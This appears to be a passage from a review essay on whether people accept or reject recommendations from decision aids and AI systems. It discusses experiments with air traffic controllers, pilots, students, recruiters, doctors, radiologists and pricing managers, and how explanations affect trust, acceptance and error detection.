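
*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on pension investments in which everyone received advice from AI, but the recommended portfolios differed. People's choices reflected much, but not all, of the difference between the recommendations. They therefore responded to what the AI recommended and did not simply accept or reject it as a source. Because no group received human advice, the experiment cannot show whether people followed the advice only partly because it came from a machine or because they follow all advice only partly.

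In Maier, Wong and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or received no advice, before deciding what to give. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so the ratings may reflect better arguments as much as a liking for AI. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about which source people would follow when advice does affect them.

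As in Westin's experiment, people's opinions of the source are a poor guide to their behaviour. Some recent work has also found the opposite preference, with people rating a language model above a human adviser, so a fixed distrust of machines is unlikely to explain refusals in general.

### Why refusal rises with mismatch

A general distrust of machines could explain why the Shannon controllers refused some advisories of both kinds, but not why they refused their colleagues' solutions more often than their own.

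Confidence in oneself explains these rejections better than distrust of machines does, because it makes a difference only when the operator and the aid disagree. A controller who trusts nobody else's judgement will still accept an advisory to do what they had already planned. Confidence also varies from one decision to the next and can be misplaced, as *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out, so the same operator might refuse one recommendation and accept another. But this explanation relies on the other accounts, because the confident controller either infers that the aid is wrong, as an overconfident physician would, or prefers the familiar plan.

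Confidence alone also does not explain why people often rely less on advice the further it is from their own estimate. Logg and colleagues looked for this effect in the photograph experiment and reported none, but their test could have missed it. The advice was 163 pounds, and they tested whether people's first estimates were related to how much they relied on it. Someone who guessed 143 and someone who guessed 183 were equally far from the advice, so both might have discounted it heavily because of the distance without producing the relationship the test looked for.

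Westin's design varied both source and mismatch, so it could show how the two combine if it were repeated with many more controllers and with advisories that arrive after the controllers have formed a plan. If the automation label reduced acceptance of matched and mismatched advisories by the same amount, distrust of machines would be a separate cause of refusal. If it mainly reduced acceptance of mismatched advisories, disagreement would be lowering controllers' acceptance of a machine's advice more than a colleague's.

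## Does explaining an unexpected recommendation make operators accept it?

The four accounts predict different results if the controller's screen shows a reason for slowing aircraft A. If operators reject recommendations because the reasoning is opaque, an explanation should raise acceptance mainly when the recommendation is unexpected, because a controller who already planned to slow A needs no explanation.

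If a controller refuses an advisory because it differs from the solution they had in mind, describing what the advisory will do should make little difference, because the controller already understands it and prefers the turn. The description could even lower acceptance by showing how much the advisory differs from what the controller wanted.

According to the inference account, operators treat a system's disagreement with them as evidence about its accuracy. An explanation gives them better evidence, so good reasons should raise acceptance and poor ones should lower it. Operators' opinion of the system should also depend less on whether it agrees with them.

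Explanations are least likely to help when operators reject a recommendation because of its source. An explanation might make a machine seem more competent to someone who distrusts machines, but it can't help operators who are too sure of themselves to read it. Self-assured players in Schaffer and colleagues' game often didn't read the explanations for this reason.

### Pilots choosing a diversion airport

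Some of the most favourable evidence for explanation comes from a NASA simulation of emergency landings. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of experience, to act as a ground operator who finds airports for aircraft that cannot land where they planned. A program assessed the runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft on weather, terrain, runway length and other factors, and recommended the least risky. Each pilot handled six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure.

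The program displayed its recommendations in three versions. The simplest named the airport, runway and type of approach, without explanation. Another added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55 percent. The fullest also explained that figure for each stage of the flight. In every version, pilots could look up the data the program had used.

For half the aircraft, the recommended airport offered at least an 80 percent chance of landing at the first attempt. For the others, the chance was between 40 and 65 percent, and the program calculated that every alternative was worse.

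Pilots' trust, measured by questionnaire, was lowest without an explanation and highest with the fullest one. They also checked less. Without an explanation, they looked at the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation more than 60 percent of the time. With one, they did so between 28 and 44 percent of the time. Whether they looked at other airports depended on the odds:

| | No explanation | Chance of landing | Chance and reasons |
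|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at alternatives, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked at alternatives, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who followed every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pilots who followed every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, pilots also agreed with the program more when it explained more, but the effect was not statistically significant. Without an explanation, pilots followed 79 percent of the recommendations for both low-risk and high-risk aircraft. With an explanation, they followed up to 95 percent for low-risk aircraft. For high-risk aircraft, they followed 86 percent in one of the two versions with explanations and 73 percent in the other.

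The test combined the two kinds of aircraft, so it could have missed a benefit limited to low-risk ones. It also included only 12 pilots, who already accepted most recommendations. The experiment therefore leaves open whether explanation raised acceptance, but it suggests that it might when the risk is low. A 90 percent chance of landing gives a pilot reason to accept the recommendation and move on to the next aircraft, whereas a 55 percent chance is a reason to look for a better option.

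The pilots who kept looking were sensible to do so, because the figure of 55 percent doesn't show whether another airport would offer 60 percent. The program had already made that comparison, but it displayed the risk for another airport only if the pilot asked. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested that the program make its decisions in effectively the way it already did, so even the fullest explanation had apparently not made the program's method clear to that pilot.

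It is also unclear whether the drop in checking was good. The pilots saved time, and nothing went wrong, because the program always recommended what it calculated to be the best option. Sadler and colleagues did not include faulty recommendations, so their results do not show whether a pilot who had stopped checking would have caught one. They also did not ask pilots to choose an airport before seeing the program's choice, so their results do not show which recommendations were unexpected.

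### Grades lower than expected

Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), did measure what people expected. In a large online course, 103 students graded their own essays and several of their classmates'. A program then computed a grade for each essay from the grades other students gave it, adjusting for students who graded harshly, generously or carelessly. Kizilcec counted a student's expectations as violated if the student had graded their own essay more than two points above the computed grade.

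Students saw one of three versions of the result. One gave only the grade. Another explained that the program had adjusted it for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third gave the same explanation and also listed the individual grades and how the program had adjusted them. Students then answered four questions, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6:

| What students saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
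|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The shorter explanation eliminated the difference in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but adding individual grades brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair, and that the individual grades drew students' attention back to the result. The extra detail may also have confused students, who reported understanding the grading better with the shorter explanation.

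Disappointed students' trust was 0.70 points higher with the explanation than without it, but the trust of students who got the grade they expected was 0.48 points lower. Both differences helped close the gap in trust between the two groups. Kizilcec concludes that the explanation did not affect the second group, and with so few students in each group, the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, explaining every result would increase some users' trust but reduce others'.

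The study has two other limits as evidence about operators. One of the four questions in the trust score was about how well students understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score just by improving their understanding. The students also had no way to refuse the grade, so the study measured trust rather than acceptance.

The wording may also have mattered. The text presented the adjustment as a correction for unfair graders, which is reassuring as well as informative. Kizilcec thinks such an explanation may need this framing to work. An equally accurate text that described only the statistics might have done less to calm a disappointed student.

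### When people can see how a system works

Satisfied users also lost confidence in an experiment with a much simpler program. For *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a web page called the E-meter, where people described an emotional experience and a dial showed how positive or negative the program rated their writing. The program added up scores for individual words. One version showed only the dial, while the other also coloured each word the program had counted, green for positive and orange or red for negative, which revealed nearly everything about how it worked.

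In a first study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the program. One who had seen only the dial called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. When the colours appeared, this student saw that the program had probably counted "my best friend" as positive in a sentence about the friend's arrest, and became more forgiving. Another student had assumed that the program compared the number of positive and negative words. The paper takes its title from this student's complaint that the coloured words didn't fit that theory.

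The second study measured this in 41 people online. Springer and Whittaker asked them how positive their writing was and how positive the program had judged it to be, and used the difference to measure how much the program had violated their expectations. Among people who saw only the dial, the larger this difference was, the less accurate they thought the program was, with a very strong correlation of −0.90. Among those who saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

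The coloured words raised people's opinion of the program when it had disagreed with them and lowered their opinion when it had agreed. In the equation Springer and Whittaker fitted to the results, the effect changes from negative to positive when the two ratings are about 1.3 scale points apart.

Both reactions make sense. The program was crude; for example, it counted "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". People who had agreed with the dial learned that the program had reached the right answer by a poor method, while those who had disagreed learned that its method was at least intelligible and could see where it had gone wrong. Both groups moved towards a middling opinion of the program, which was about right, since its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100.

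Kizilcec found a similar pattern. Among students who saw only their grade, trust fell as the gap between the expected and actual grade widened (a correlation of −0.59). Among those who read the short explanation, the gap had no detectable effect on trust. This is consistent with the inference account's prediction that people who can't see how a system works judge it by whether it agrees with them, and do so less when they have better evidence. Lu and Yin's participants also relied less on agreement when they learned how accurate their model was.

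Explanation keeps users from judging a good system on one surprising answer and from giving a poor system undeserved credit for agreeing with them. This benefit is different from greater acceptance. Springer and Whittaker measured only opinions of the program, and nobody had to act on its ratings.

### Controllers and unfamiliar advisories

Westin ran an experiment that could separate the opacity and mismatch accounts. The nine Swedish trainees received matched and mismatched advisories on two displays. The simpler display marked the headings that would lead to a conflict. The other used triangles to show more about how the conflicting aircraft related to each other.

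Westin expected the more informative display to make matching less important, as the opacity account predicts. But the display had no significant effect on acceptance, and the trainees' slight preference for matched advisories appeared with both displays. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, an earlier report on the experiment, reports that this preference was not significant either. The 2016 paper describes it as similar in size to the preference in previous studies. With nine people and a small preference to begin with, the experiment was very unlikely to show an explanation reducing it.

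The trainees strongly preferred the more informative display and understood it better. People's liking for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it will change which recommendations they accept.

With the triangles, the trainees also more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed, or its speed and heading together. Westin had taken the matched advisories from solutions they had produced on the simpler display, so these may no longer have matched what the trainees wanted. That is a problem for the experiment, but the change in the trainees' solutions suggests that explanation could also help before an advisory appears. If the controller's display had made the effect of speed changes easier to see, the controller might already have thought of slowing aircraft A and would have had no reason to be surprised by the advisory.

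*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* reports another experiment, in which 16 participants were shown an aid's reasoning in one of two ways. One group saw the variables that the aid had used, and the other could infer them from the display. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted advisories. Both could also preview the advisory and compare it with their own solution. Because neither group went without help, the experiment provides little evidence about whether operators accept more advisories with an explanation than without one.

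In the larger trial in Italy and Sweden, Westin and colleagues made such a comparison using three displays. The simplest showed only a line for the recommended heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the most detailed also gave a written explanation with the intended distance between the aircraft. The researchers expected more information to make controllers respond more favourably, especially when the advisory differed from their own solution.

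The researchers found that extra information had no significant overall effect on whether controllers accepted the advisories, though acceptance tended to be lower with it. In one of the Italian conflicts, it raised controllers' agreement with the advisories based on the group's solutions but lowered their agreement with the personal and optimised ones.

The distance between the aircraft seems to explain part of this. When the optimised advisory's target distance was close to what a controller usually left, extra information made no difference or improved the controller's response. When the target distance was different, extra information generally led the controller to change the advisory more and rate it lower. In the other Italian conflict, controllers with different preferences agreed with the optimised advisories more than the others did on the simplest display, but tended to agree with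 them less on the most detailed one. This comparison, like the others between these groups, needs confirming.

Westin and colleagues suggest that the written explanation made it easier for controllers to compare the planned distance with the one they preferred. A controller who likes to leave eight miles between aircraft might accept "slow A to 450 knots" without thinking about the distance, then refuse the same advisory after reading that the aircraft will pass 5.5 miles apart. Here the explanation causes the refusal by making clear exactly what the advisory will do, which the mismatch account allows and the opacity account does not.

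Westin and colleagues argued that explanations should help air traffic controllers make an informed decision rather than persuade them to agree, since the best solution to a conflict depends partly on what the controller prefers.

Counting only acceptances and refusals can also mislead, because these controllers could modify an advisory. Intensive-care clinicians have similar choices when a system recommends both fluids and a drug. They often follow one part and reject or postpone the other. An explanation might therefore persuade a doctor to give more fluid but not to accept the whole recommendation.

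### Explanations of wrong ratings

Hunsicker and colleagues also used their hiring experiment to test the effect of explanations when the system is wrong. The participants, 40 percent of whom had experience as recruiters, read each applicant's CV and saw the system's rating, which was much too low for half the applicants. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors, including the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered each rating.

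When the rating was too low, the researchers also made the chart's bars too low. One applicant spoke fluent English and had an above-average grade, but the chart counted both against them. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong, so Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to make the wrong ratings more surprising. They expected people to trust these ratings less as a result and move further away from them.

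People noticed that the wrong ratings were more unexpected, scoring them 3.36 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.74 for the accurate ones. They also trusted the system less after wrong ratings (2.53 compared with 2.97). The charts did not strengthen either reaction. People who saw them felt they understood the system better (3.04 compared with 2.58) and stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who saw no charts.

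The correlation that Hunsicker and colleagues report is the reverse of what an explanation should produce, but it implies a difference of only about three points on a 100-point scale. That is small, given that participants ended up about 27 points away from the wrong ratings on average. The correlation also needs to be replicated, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after failing to find the effect they had predicted.

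The charts also made no significant difference when the ratings were accurate, even though people had room to follow those ratings more closely. Their own ratings differed from the accurate ones by nearly 15 points on average. The explanations therefore increased the use of bad advice somewhat, without detectably increasing the use of good advice. Accounting for recruiting experience did not change the results.

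Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation can convince people whatever it contains. A chart may make a system look open and competent, or make people feel they understand it and so stop checking. They cite research in which people trusted inaccurate systems even when the explanations were nonsensical. Springer and Whittaker mention animations that only appeared to show how a system worked but still made people overconfident in it.

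The content of the charts may have mattered too. They showed specific reasons for the low ratings, and some participants may have believed the chart instead of checking the CV. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group who saw a chart irrelevant to the rating. If that chart had also kept people close to the wrong ratings, its content could not have been the reason.

The role of surprise is not certain, because the researchers controlled how accurate the ratings were but only measured how surprised people felt. They measured surprise and trust at the same time, so people who had already decided that the system was poor may have described its ratings as unexpected for that reason.

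The distance between people's ratings and the system's is also an awkward measure of behaviour. Wrong ratings increased this distance by 12.3 points, and the feeling of surprise statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. But someone who ignored the system and judged every applicant from the CV alone would also be further from the wrong ratings than from the accurate ones, because the wrong ratings were further from the truth. Some of the remaining 7 points may therefore have nothing to do with how people reacted to the system.

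Other research has not settled whether explanations more often make people accept inaccurate recommendations or help them detect errors. Hunsicker and colleagues cite four studies that found the first effect and others that found the second.

### Why persuasion and understanding need separate measures

An explanation can make a recommendation more persuasive without helping the operator judge it. Researchers cannot detect this by measuring acceptance alone. Suppose, for example, that controllers receive 100 sound advisories and 100 wrong ones. They decide correctly when they accept a sound advisory or refuse a wrong one.

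| | Sound advisories accepted | Wrong advisories accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Persuasive explanation | 75 | 55 | 120 |
| Informative explanation | 75 | 25 | 150 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of accepted advisories from 100 to 130 but does not change the number of right decisions. With the informative explanation, operators still accept 100 advisories but make 30 more right decisions. A researcher who recorded only acceptance would recommend the persuasive explanation and conclude that the informative one had no effect.

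The persuasive explanation compares better with the informative one when the aid is usually right. If 90 of every 100 advisories were sound, controllers would make 60 right decisions without an explanation, 72 with the persuasive one and 75 with the informative one. Although a designer might reasonably consider a difference of three decisions too small to matter, controllers would follow 5.5 wrong advisories out of every 100 advisories with the persuasive explanation, compared with 2.5 with the informative one, and a single wrong advisory could put two aircraft on a collision course.

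Every refusal of a sound advisory counts as a mistake in these figures, although the controller's own plan may work just as well. To tell whether a refusal was a mistake, researchers would have to compare the controller's solution with the aid's.

Understanding should be measured separately because it can also change without affecting acceptance. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested this with 122 people who read recommendations for leisure activities, such as a film screening or a cooking workshop. Six sentences explained each recommendation, covering details such as price, travel and availability. Everyone read the same sentences, but their order varied. One version ordered them according to what each reader had emphasised when writing about earlier offers.

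After the text disappeared, participants decided whether to accept the recommendation and then answered questions about what they had read. They got 86.5 percent of the questions right when the order reflected their own emphasis, and between 64 and 73 percent with three other orders. They accepted 39 percent of the recommendations in that version and between 41 and 46 percent in the others, differences small enough to be due to chance.

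Participants answered from memory, so the personal order may have helped them remember the text more than understand it. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what would happen without one. Better understanding would not necessarily make everyone say yes, because someone who understands the price of a cooking workshop may decide that it costs too much.

Trust should also be measured separately from acceptance, because people who can check a recommendation for themselves do not need to trust the system that made it. In the NASA simulation, explanation raised pilots' trust in the system without significantly raising acceptance. Westin describes research by Cramer and colleagues in which people accepted more recommendations from an art recommender when it explained its choices, but did not trust it more.

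### When explanation raises acceptance

Explanation is most likely to raise acceptance when the operator lacks a piece of information and has no settled plan. Users of the art recommender fit this description, since most people have no plan for which picture to look at next. So do the players of Schaffer's game who said they knew least about it, and they were the only players who followed the advice more often when it was explained. An experienced controller facing a familiar conflict does not fit the description. None of the air traffic control experiments found that explanation significantly raised acceptance, but most were small and could have missed a moderate effect.

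The information also has to support the recommendation. Pilots stopped looking for other airports when they read that the odds were good, and kept looking when they read that the odds were poor. Controllers responded worse to extra information when it revealed a distance between the aircraft that they would not have chosen. Before adding an explanation, a designer can therefore ask whether operators would accept the recommendation if they knew everything about it. If many would still prefer their own plan, a clearer explanation will mostly make them more confident in refusing.

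For such operators, the explanation would have to show what the recommendation offers that their own plan does not. Westin and colleagues suggest this as the next step for air traffic control. Their displays described the advisory but did not explain why it was better than the controller's own plan, so their results do not show that such comparisons fail.

Operators must also have time to use the explanation, and a busy controller may have time for only one line of text. Westin's review describes experiments by Helldin in which showing people more about a system's reasoning and uncertainty made their trust better match its abilities, but also increased their workload and the time they took to decide. Bass and colleagues, also cited in the review, asked people to estimate the risk of a conflict between aircraft. Showing them the point where the aircraft would come closest did not improve their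 estimates, apparently because the display was confusing and they had too little training. A later study did find an improvement.

An explanation may help more if it covers the system's mistakes. Westin describes a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who learned why a target-detection aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the aid is accurate enough to justify it, but an operator who knows why an aid fails can also tell when to ignore it. A controller who knows that the aid takes its speeds from flight plans has a reason to check aircraft B's actual speed before slowing A. Finding that the flight-plan speed was wrong would then be no reason to give up on the aid's other advisories.

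## Do operators reject the right recommendations?

An operator who refuses one recommendation in five may be doing the job well or badly, depending on which ones they refuse. Many of the experiments described so far cannot show whether operators refuse the right ones, because all the recommendations were sound. The Shannon controllers never saw an advisory that would have failed, and the NASA program always recommended the airport it calculated to be best.

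### Four outcomes

Accepting a right recommendation and rejecting a wrong one are good outcomes. Rejecting a right one is usually disuse, and accepting a wrong one is overreliance.

The same rejection rate can come from very different mixtures of the four. Suppose three radiologists each read the same 100 scans with an aid that answers yes or no to whether a scan shows a tumour. The aid is right about 80 of them, and each radiologist rejects 20 of its answers:

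| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 | 70 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 80 | 68 |

Accepting every answer from the aid would give 80 correct decisions. Radiologist A did better than that, and B did no better. C rejected a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, as someone rejecting answers at random would, and did worse than the aid alone.

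On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one, so rejections help if more than half of them are of wrong answers. Most decisions have more than two options. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one, and a controller who rejects a sound advisory may have an equally safe plan.

### Noticing wrong recommendations

Surprise can help operators if wrong recommendations surprise them more often than right ones do, and there is some evidence that they do. Hunsicker's participants found the wrong ratings of job applicants more unexpected than the accurate ones, and in other experiments people have departed from wrong recommendations more often than from right ones.

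In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to distinguish between similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. The recommendations came from real image-recognition models, but the researchers picked the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong. Participants went against 9.5 percent of the right recommendations and 28.7 percent of the wrong ones.

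That difference is smaller than it should have been. Participants also answered some questions without seeing the recommendation, which shows how often their own judgement would have differed from it:

| Answers that differed from the recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, right recommendation | 40.6% | 9.3% |
| Animals, wrong recommendation | 58.0% | 21.9% |
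| Crowds, right recommendation | 27.7% | 9.6% |
| Crowds, wrong recommendation | 71.4% | 35.4% |

Seeing a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. Assuming nobody rejected a recommendation that matched the answer they would have given alone, right recommendations corrected 77 percent of people's mistakes about animals, and wrong ones overturned 62 percent of their correct answers. For crowds, the figures were 65 and 50 percent. People kept their own answers only a little more often when those answers were right.

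Participants also departed more often from wrong recommendations that the researchers had classed as abnormal. In the crowd task, the abnormal errors involved photographs that were dark, blurry or otherwise flawed. Participants departed from 40.6 percent of these errors, compared with 30.3 percent of the normal-looking ones. In the animal task, the figures were 28.4 and 15.4 percent.

People may have noticed the warning sign when it was a blurry photograph. In the animal task, the warning sign was that the model gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. Participants could see those numbers only by watching a video, and people who watched it tended to follow the recommendation more, so something about the pictures themselves may have made people doubtful. In the animal task, however, the video tended to make people who had scored well on a test of maths and logic follow the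 recommendation less, so some knowledge may be needed to recognise that a model is guessing.

Doctors were much more selective in a simulated intensive care unit in London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and vasopressors for the next hour, both before and after seeing a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. Four recommendations were safe. The other two involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected heart valves and high blood pressure.

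The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. They stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In 40 percent of cases, doctors had already asked for a senior opinion before seeing any recommendation, so not all of these requests were a reaction to the unsafe dose.

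A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, a rate no hospital would tolerate. If one in 20 were unsafe, and doctors stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation, they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones out of every 1,000 recommendations. Their interventions would still be worthwhile if letting an unsafe dose through were more than about seven times as bad as stopping a safe one. The difference may well be that large, since a doctor who stops a safe recommendation will usually give another reasonable dose.

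A doctor might stop the system from giving an extreme dose and still move their own prescription towards it. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of cases after seeing the recommendation, and the weight they gave it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe doses tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, which would probably have caught many of these errors.

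The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen about 37 percent more when the recommendation was unsafe. But they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. They had just assessed the patient, so they may not have needed to check again.

The main limit on this evidence is the study's definition of "unsafe". For the unsafe recommendations, Festor and colleagues chose doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a pilot test in which doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 percent of the time. The simulation therefore shows that doctors can recognise a recommendation that other doctors would also reject. It did not include recommendations that look wrong to most doctors but are better than usual practice, and a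 doctor who judges by usual practice might stop those just as reliably. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

### Examining a surprising result or dismissing it

Some operators check a recommendation before refusing it, and others refuse it at a glance. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe both among 40 radiologists at a large American hospital. Over ten months, they watched radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without explaining them, and the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's results. In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most cases.

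Lebovitz and colleagues call the use of such a tool "engaged" when professionals work out how its result relates to their own judgement, even if they then reject the result, and "unengaged" when they accept or ignore it with little reflection.

Radiologists looking for lung cancer engaged with their tool, which marked possible nodules on CT scans. When it marked a spot they had not marked themselves, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist who saw three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another quickly recognised two marks as normal bone.

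Radiologists looking for breast cancer had a similar tool, but they usually glanced at its marks and then dismissed them. Each radiologist saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so even one more minute per patient would have added over an hour and a half to the day. They had also learned from years of experience that the tool marked many harmless calcium deposits.

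The third department estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists there compared each X-ray with textbook images at one-year intervals, whereas the tool gave ages in years and months. One radiologist put a child's bone age between 8 and 9 and saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. The radiologist looked again at the same X-ray and book, found nothing new and kept the original estimate.

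All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only one department regularly used the results. The chest radiologists did not know why their tool had marked a spot, but they could look at it in several ways and decide for themselves. The bone-age radiologists had only one image to check their tool's number against. The opacity account may therefore need to distinguish between seeing the reasons for a recommendation and being able to test it, because operators with good evidence of their own can sometimes do without the reasons.

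Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether the dismissals did any harm, because they lacked full information on what happened to the patients. Their study therefore does not show that the chest radiologists were right and the others careless. If nearly all of a tool's marks are harmless, dismissing them quickly may be a good use of three minutes. But the chest radiologists said that their tool occasionally found a real nodule they had missed, which gave them a reason to keep checking.

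### Accepting a suggestion one cannot explain

A surprising suggestion can also lead people to abandon a good answer. In *Sensemaking and AI* (2026), di Prisco and Dello Russo used three experiments to study how people respond to a suggestion that does not fit their understanding of a task, and whether their response changes when that understanding has just failed.

Participants solved four missing-number puzzles. The early puzzles led them to expect increasing numbers. The third was ambiguous, and the researchers told some participants that their answer was right and others that it was wrong. The fourth was the sequence 4, 12, ?, 28, ?. The obvious solution is to add eight each time, which gives 20 and 36. An AI tool, which the researchers described as 70 percent accurate, suggested 40 and 36 instead, so the sequence rose to 40 and then fell to 28. Nobody who worked without the tool gave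 that answer.

The first experiment included 193 people, of whom 93 saw the suggestion. The odds ratios that di Prisco and Dello Russo report correspond to these numbers:

| Response to the suggestion | After hearing "right" (41 people) | After hearing "wrong" (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed it with little or no thought | 22 | 9 |
| Tried to explain it, then refused it | 12 | 23 |
| Accepted it without being able to explain it | 6 | 18 |
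| Accepted it and explained it | 1 | 2 |

People who believed they had got the third puzzle right mostly dismissed the suggestion without trying to understand it, and 17 percent accepted it. Those who believed they had got it wrong were more likely to try to understand it, and 38 percent accepted it. The experiment probably understates refusal, because the researchers excluded another 39 people, about 30 percent of those who had the option to see the suggestion, who chose not to click on it.

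Accepting an answer they could not explain was usually a poor bet for participants, because the researchers had told them that such an answer would earn only half the bonus if it was right. A suggestion with a 70 percent chance of being right was therefore worth about 35 percent of the bonus. Participants who could explain their own answer should have preferred it unless they thought it had less than a 35 percent chance of being right. One bad result on an earlier puzzle seems a weak reason to doubt their own answer that much.

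In the second experiment, 50 management students thought aloud as they worked. Those told they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Eleven students accepted the suggestion, and seven of them spent all their remaining time looking for a rule that would justify it. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting", in which a person stops trying to solve the puzzle and tries to explain the AI's answer instead.

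"Blind" acceptance can therefore involve a lot of work, but that work helps to catch errors only if the person is prepared to conclude that the recommendation is wrong. Five of the six students who accepted the suggestion without explaining it had first tried to find an explanation. The students were looking for any rule that fitted, and when they found none, some still assumed that one existed. The chest radiologists also worked hard on surprising results, but they went back to the scan, which could show that a mark was bone.

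The third experiment measured the harm from rejecting correct suggestions. All 163 participants were told that they had got the third puzzle wrong. One group then received no suggestion. A second received 16 and 44, which continue the increasing pattern because each number is the sum of the two before it. A third received the unusual suggestion from the earlier experiments, and a fourth received 48 and 36, which fit no valid pattern.

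| Suggestion | People who accepted it | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 89.7% |
| Valid and expected (16 and 44) | 19 of 40 | 90% |
| Valid but unexpected (40 and 36) | 10 of 43 | 100% |
| Wrong (48 and 36) | 12 of 40 | 65% |

Most participants who received the wrong suggestion rejected it, but it still reduced the share of valid answers by about 25 percentage points. Of the 14 invalid answers they gave, 12 were the suggestion itself. They also took longer, averaging 118 seconds compared with 75 for participants who had no suggestion.

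None of the suggestions was better than the obvious answer, so the experiments cannot show what people lose when they dismiss a better one. Participants were also solving unfamiliar puzzles for small sums. But the conditions can occur in serious work. Di Prisco and Dello Russo cite the 2009 crash of Air France 447, in which wrong indications from the flight directors, the instruments that guide pilots' steering, misled a crew trained to disregard them in such a situation.

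These results suggest that the same operator may be too dismissive of recommendations while things are going well and too accepting of them once a plan has failed. The inference account can explain both, since people who have just been wrong have reason to trust themselves less. But in the experiments, the bad news about the third puzzle was false.

### What overrides cost companies

A hospital seldom learns what would have happened if a doctor had followed a recommendation instead of rejecting it, but a retailer can measure the effect of its managers' overrides by blocking some at random and comparing the results with those of the overrides it allows.

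Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Algorithms set most of its prices, but managers who specialise in one type of clothing can override them with a bigger discount. The managers may know about a new trend that is not yet in the sales data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it by country. Their overrides affected about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

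The company already had a way to estimate how much profit margin a manager's price would gain or lose compared with the algorithm's. In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the researchers blocked only overrides that this method predicted would do relatively badly. Profit rose on average, and it rose most where the blocked overrides had been predicted to do worst. In the second, which covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked all overrides. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly.

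The overrides in the second result were a mix of good and bad, much like radiologist B's, so the result doesn't prove that overrides are harmless. Overrides that the measure predicted would do well raised profit. Again, blocking the ones it predicted would do badly seemed to help, although this time the effect was not statistically significant. The managers clearly had knowledge that the algorithm lacked, but they also intervened in many cases where they had nothing to add.

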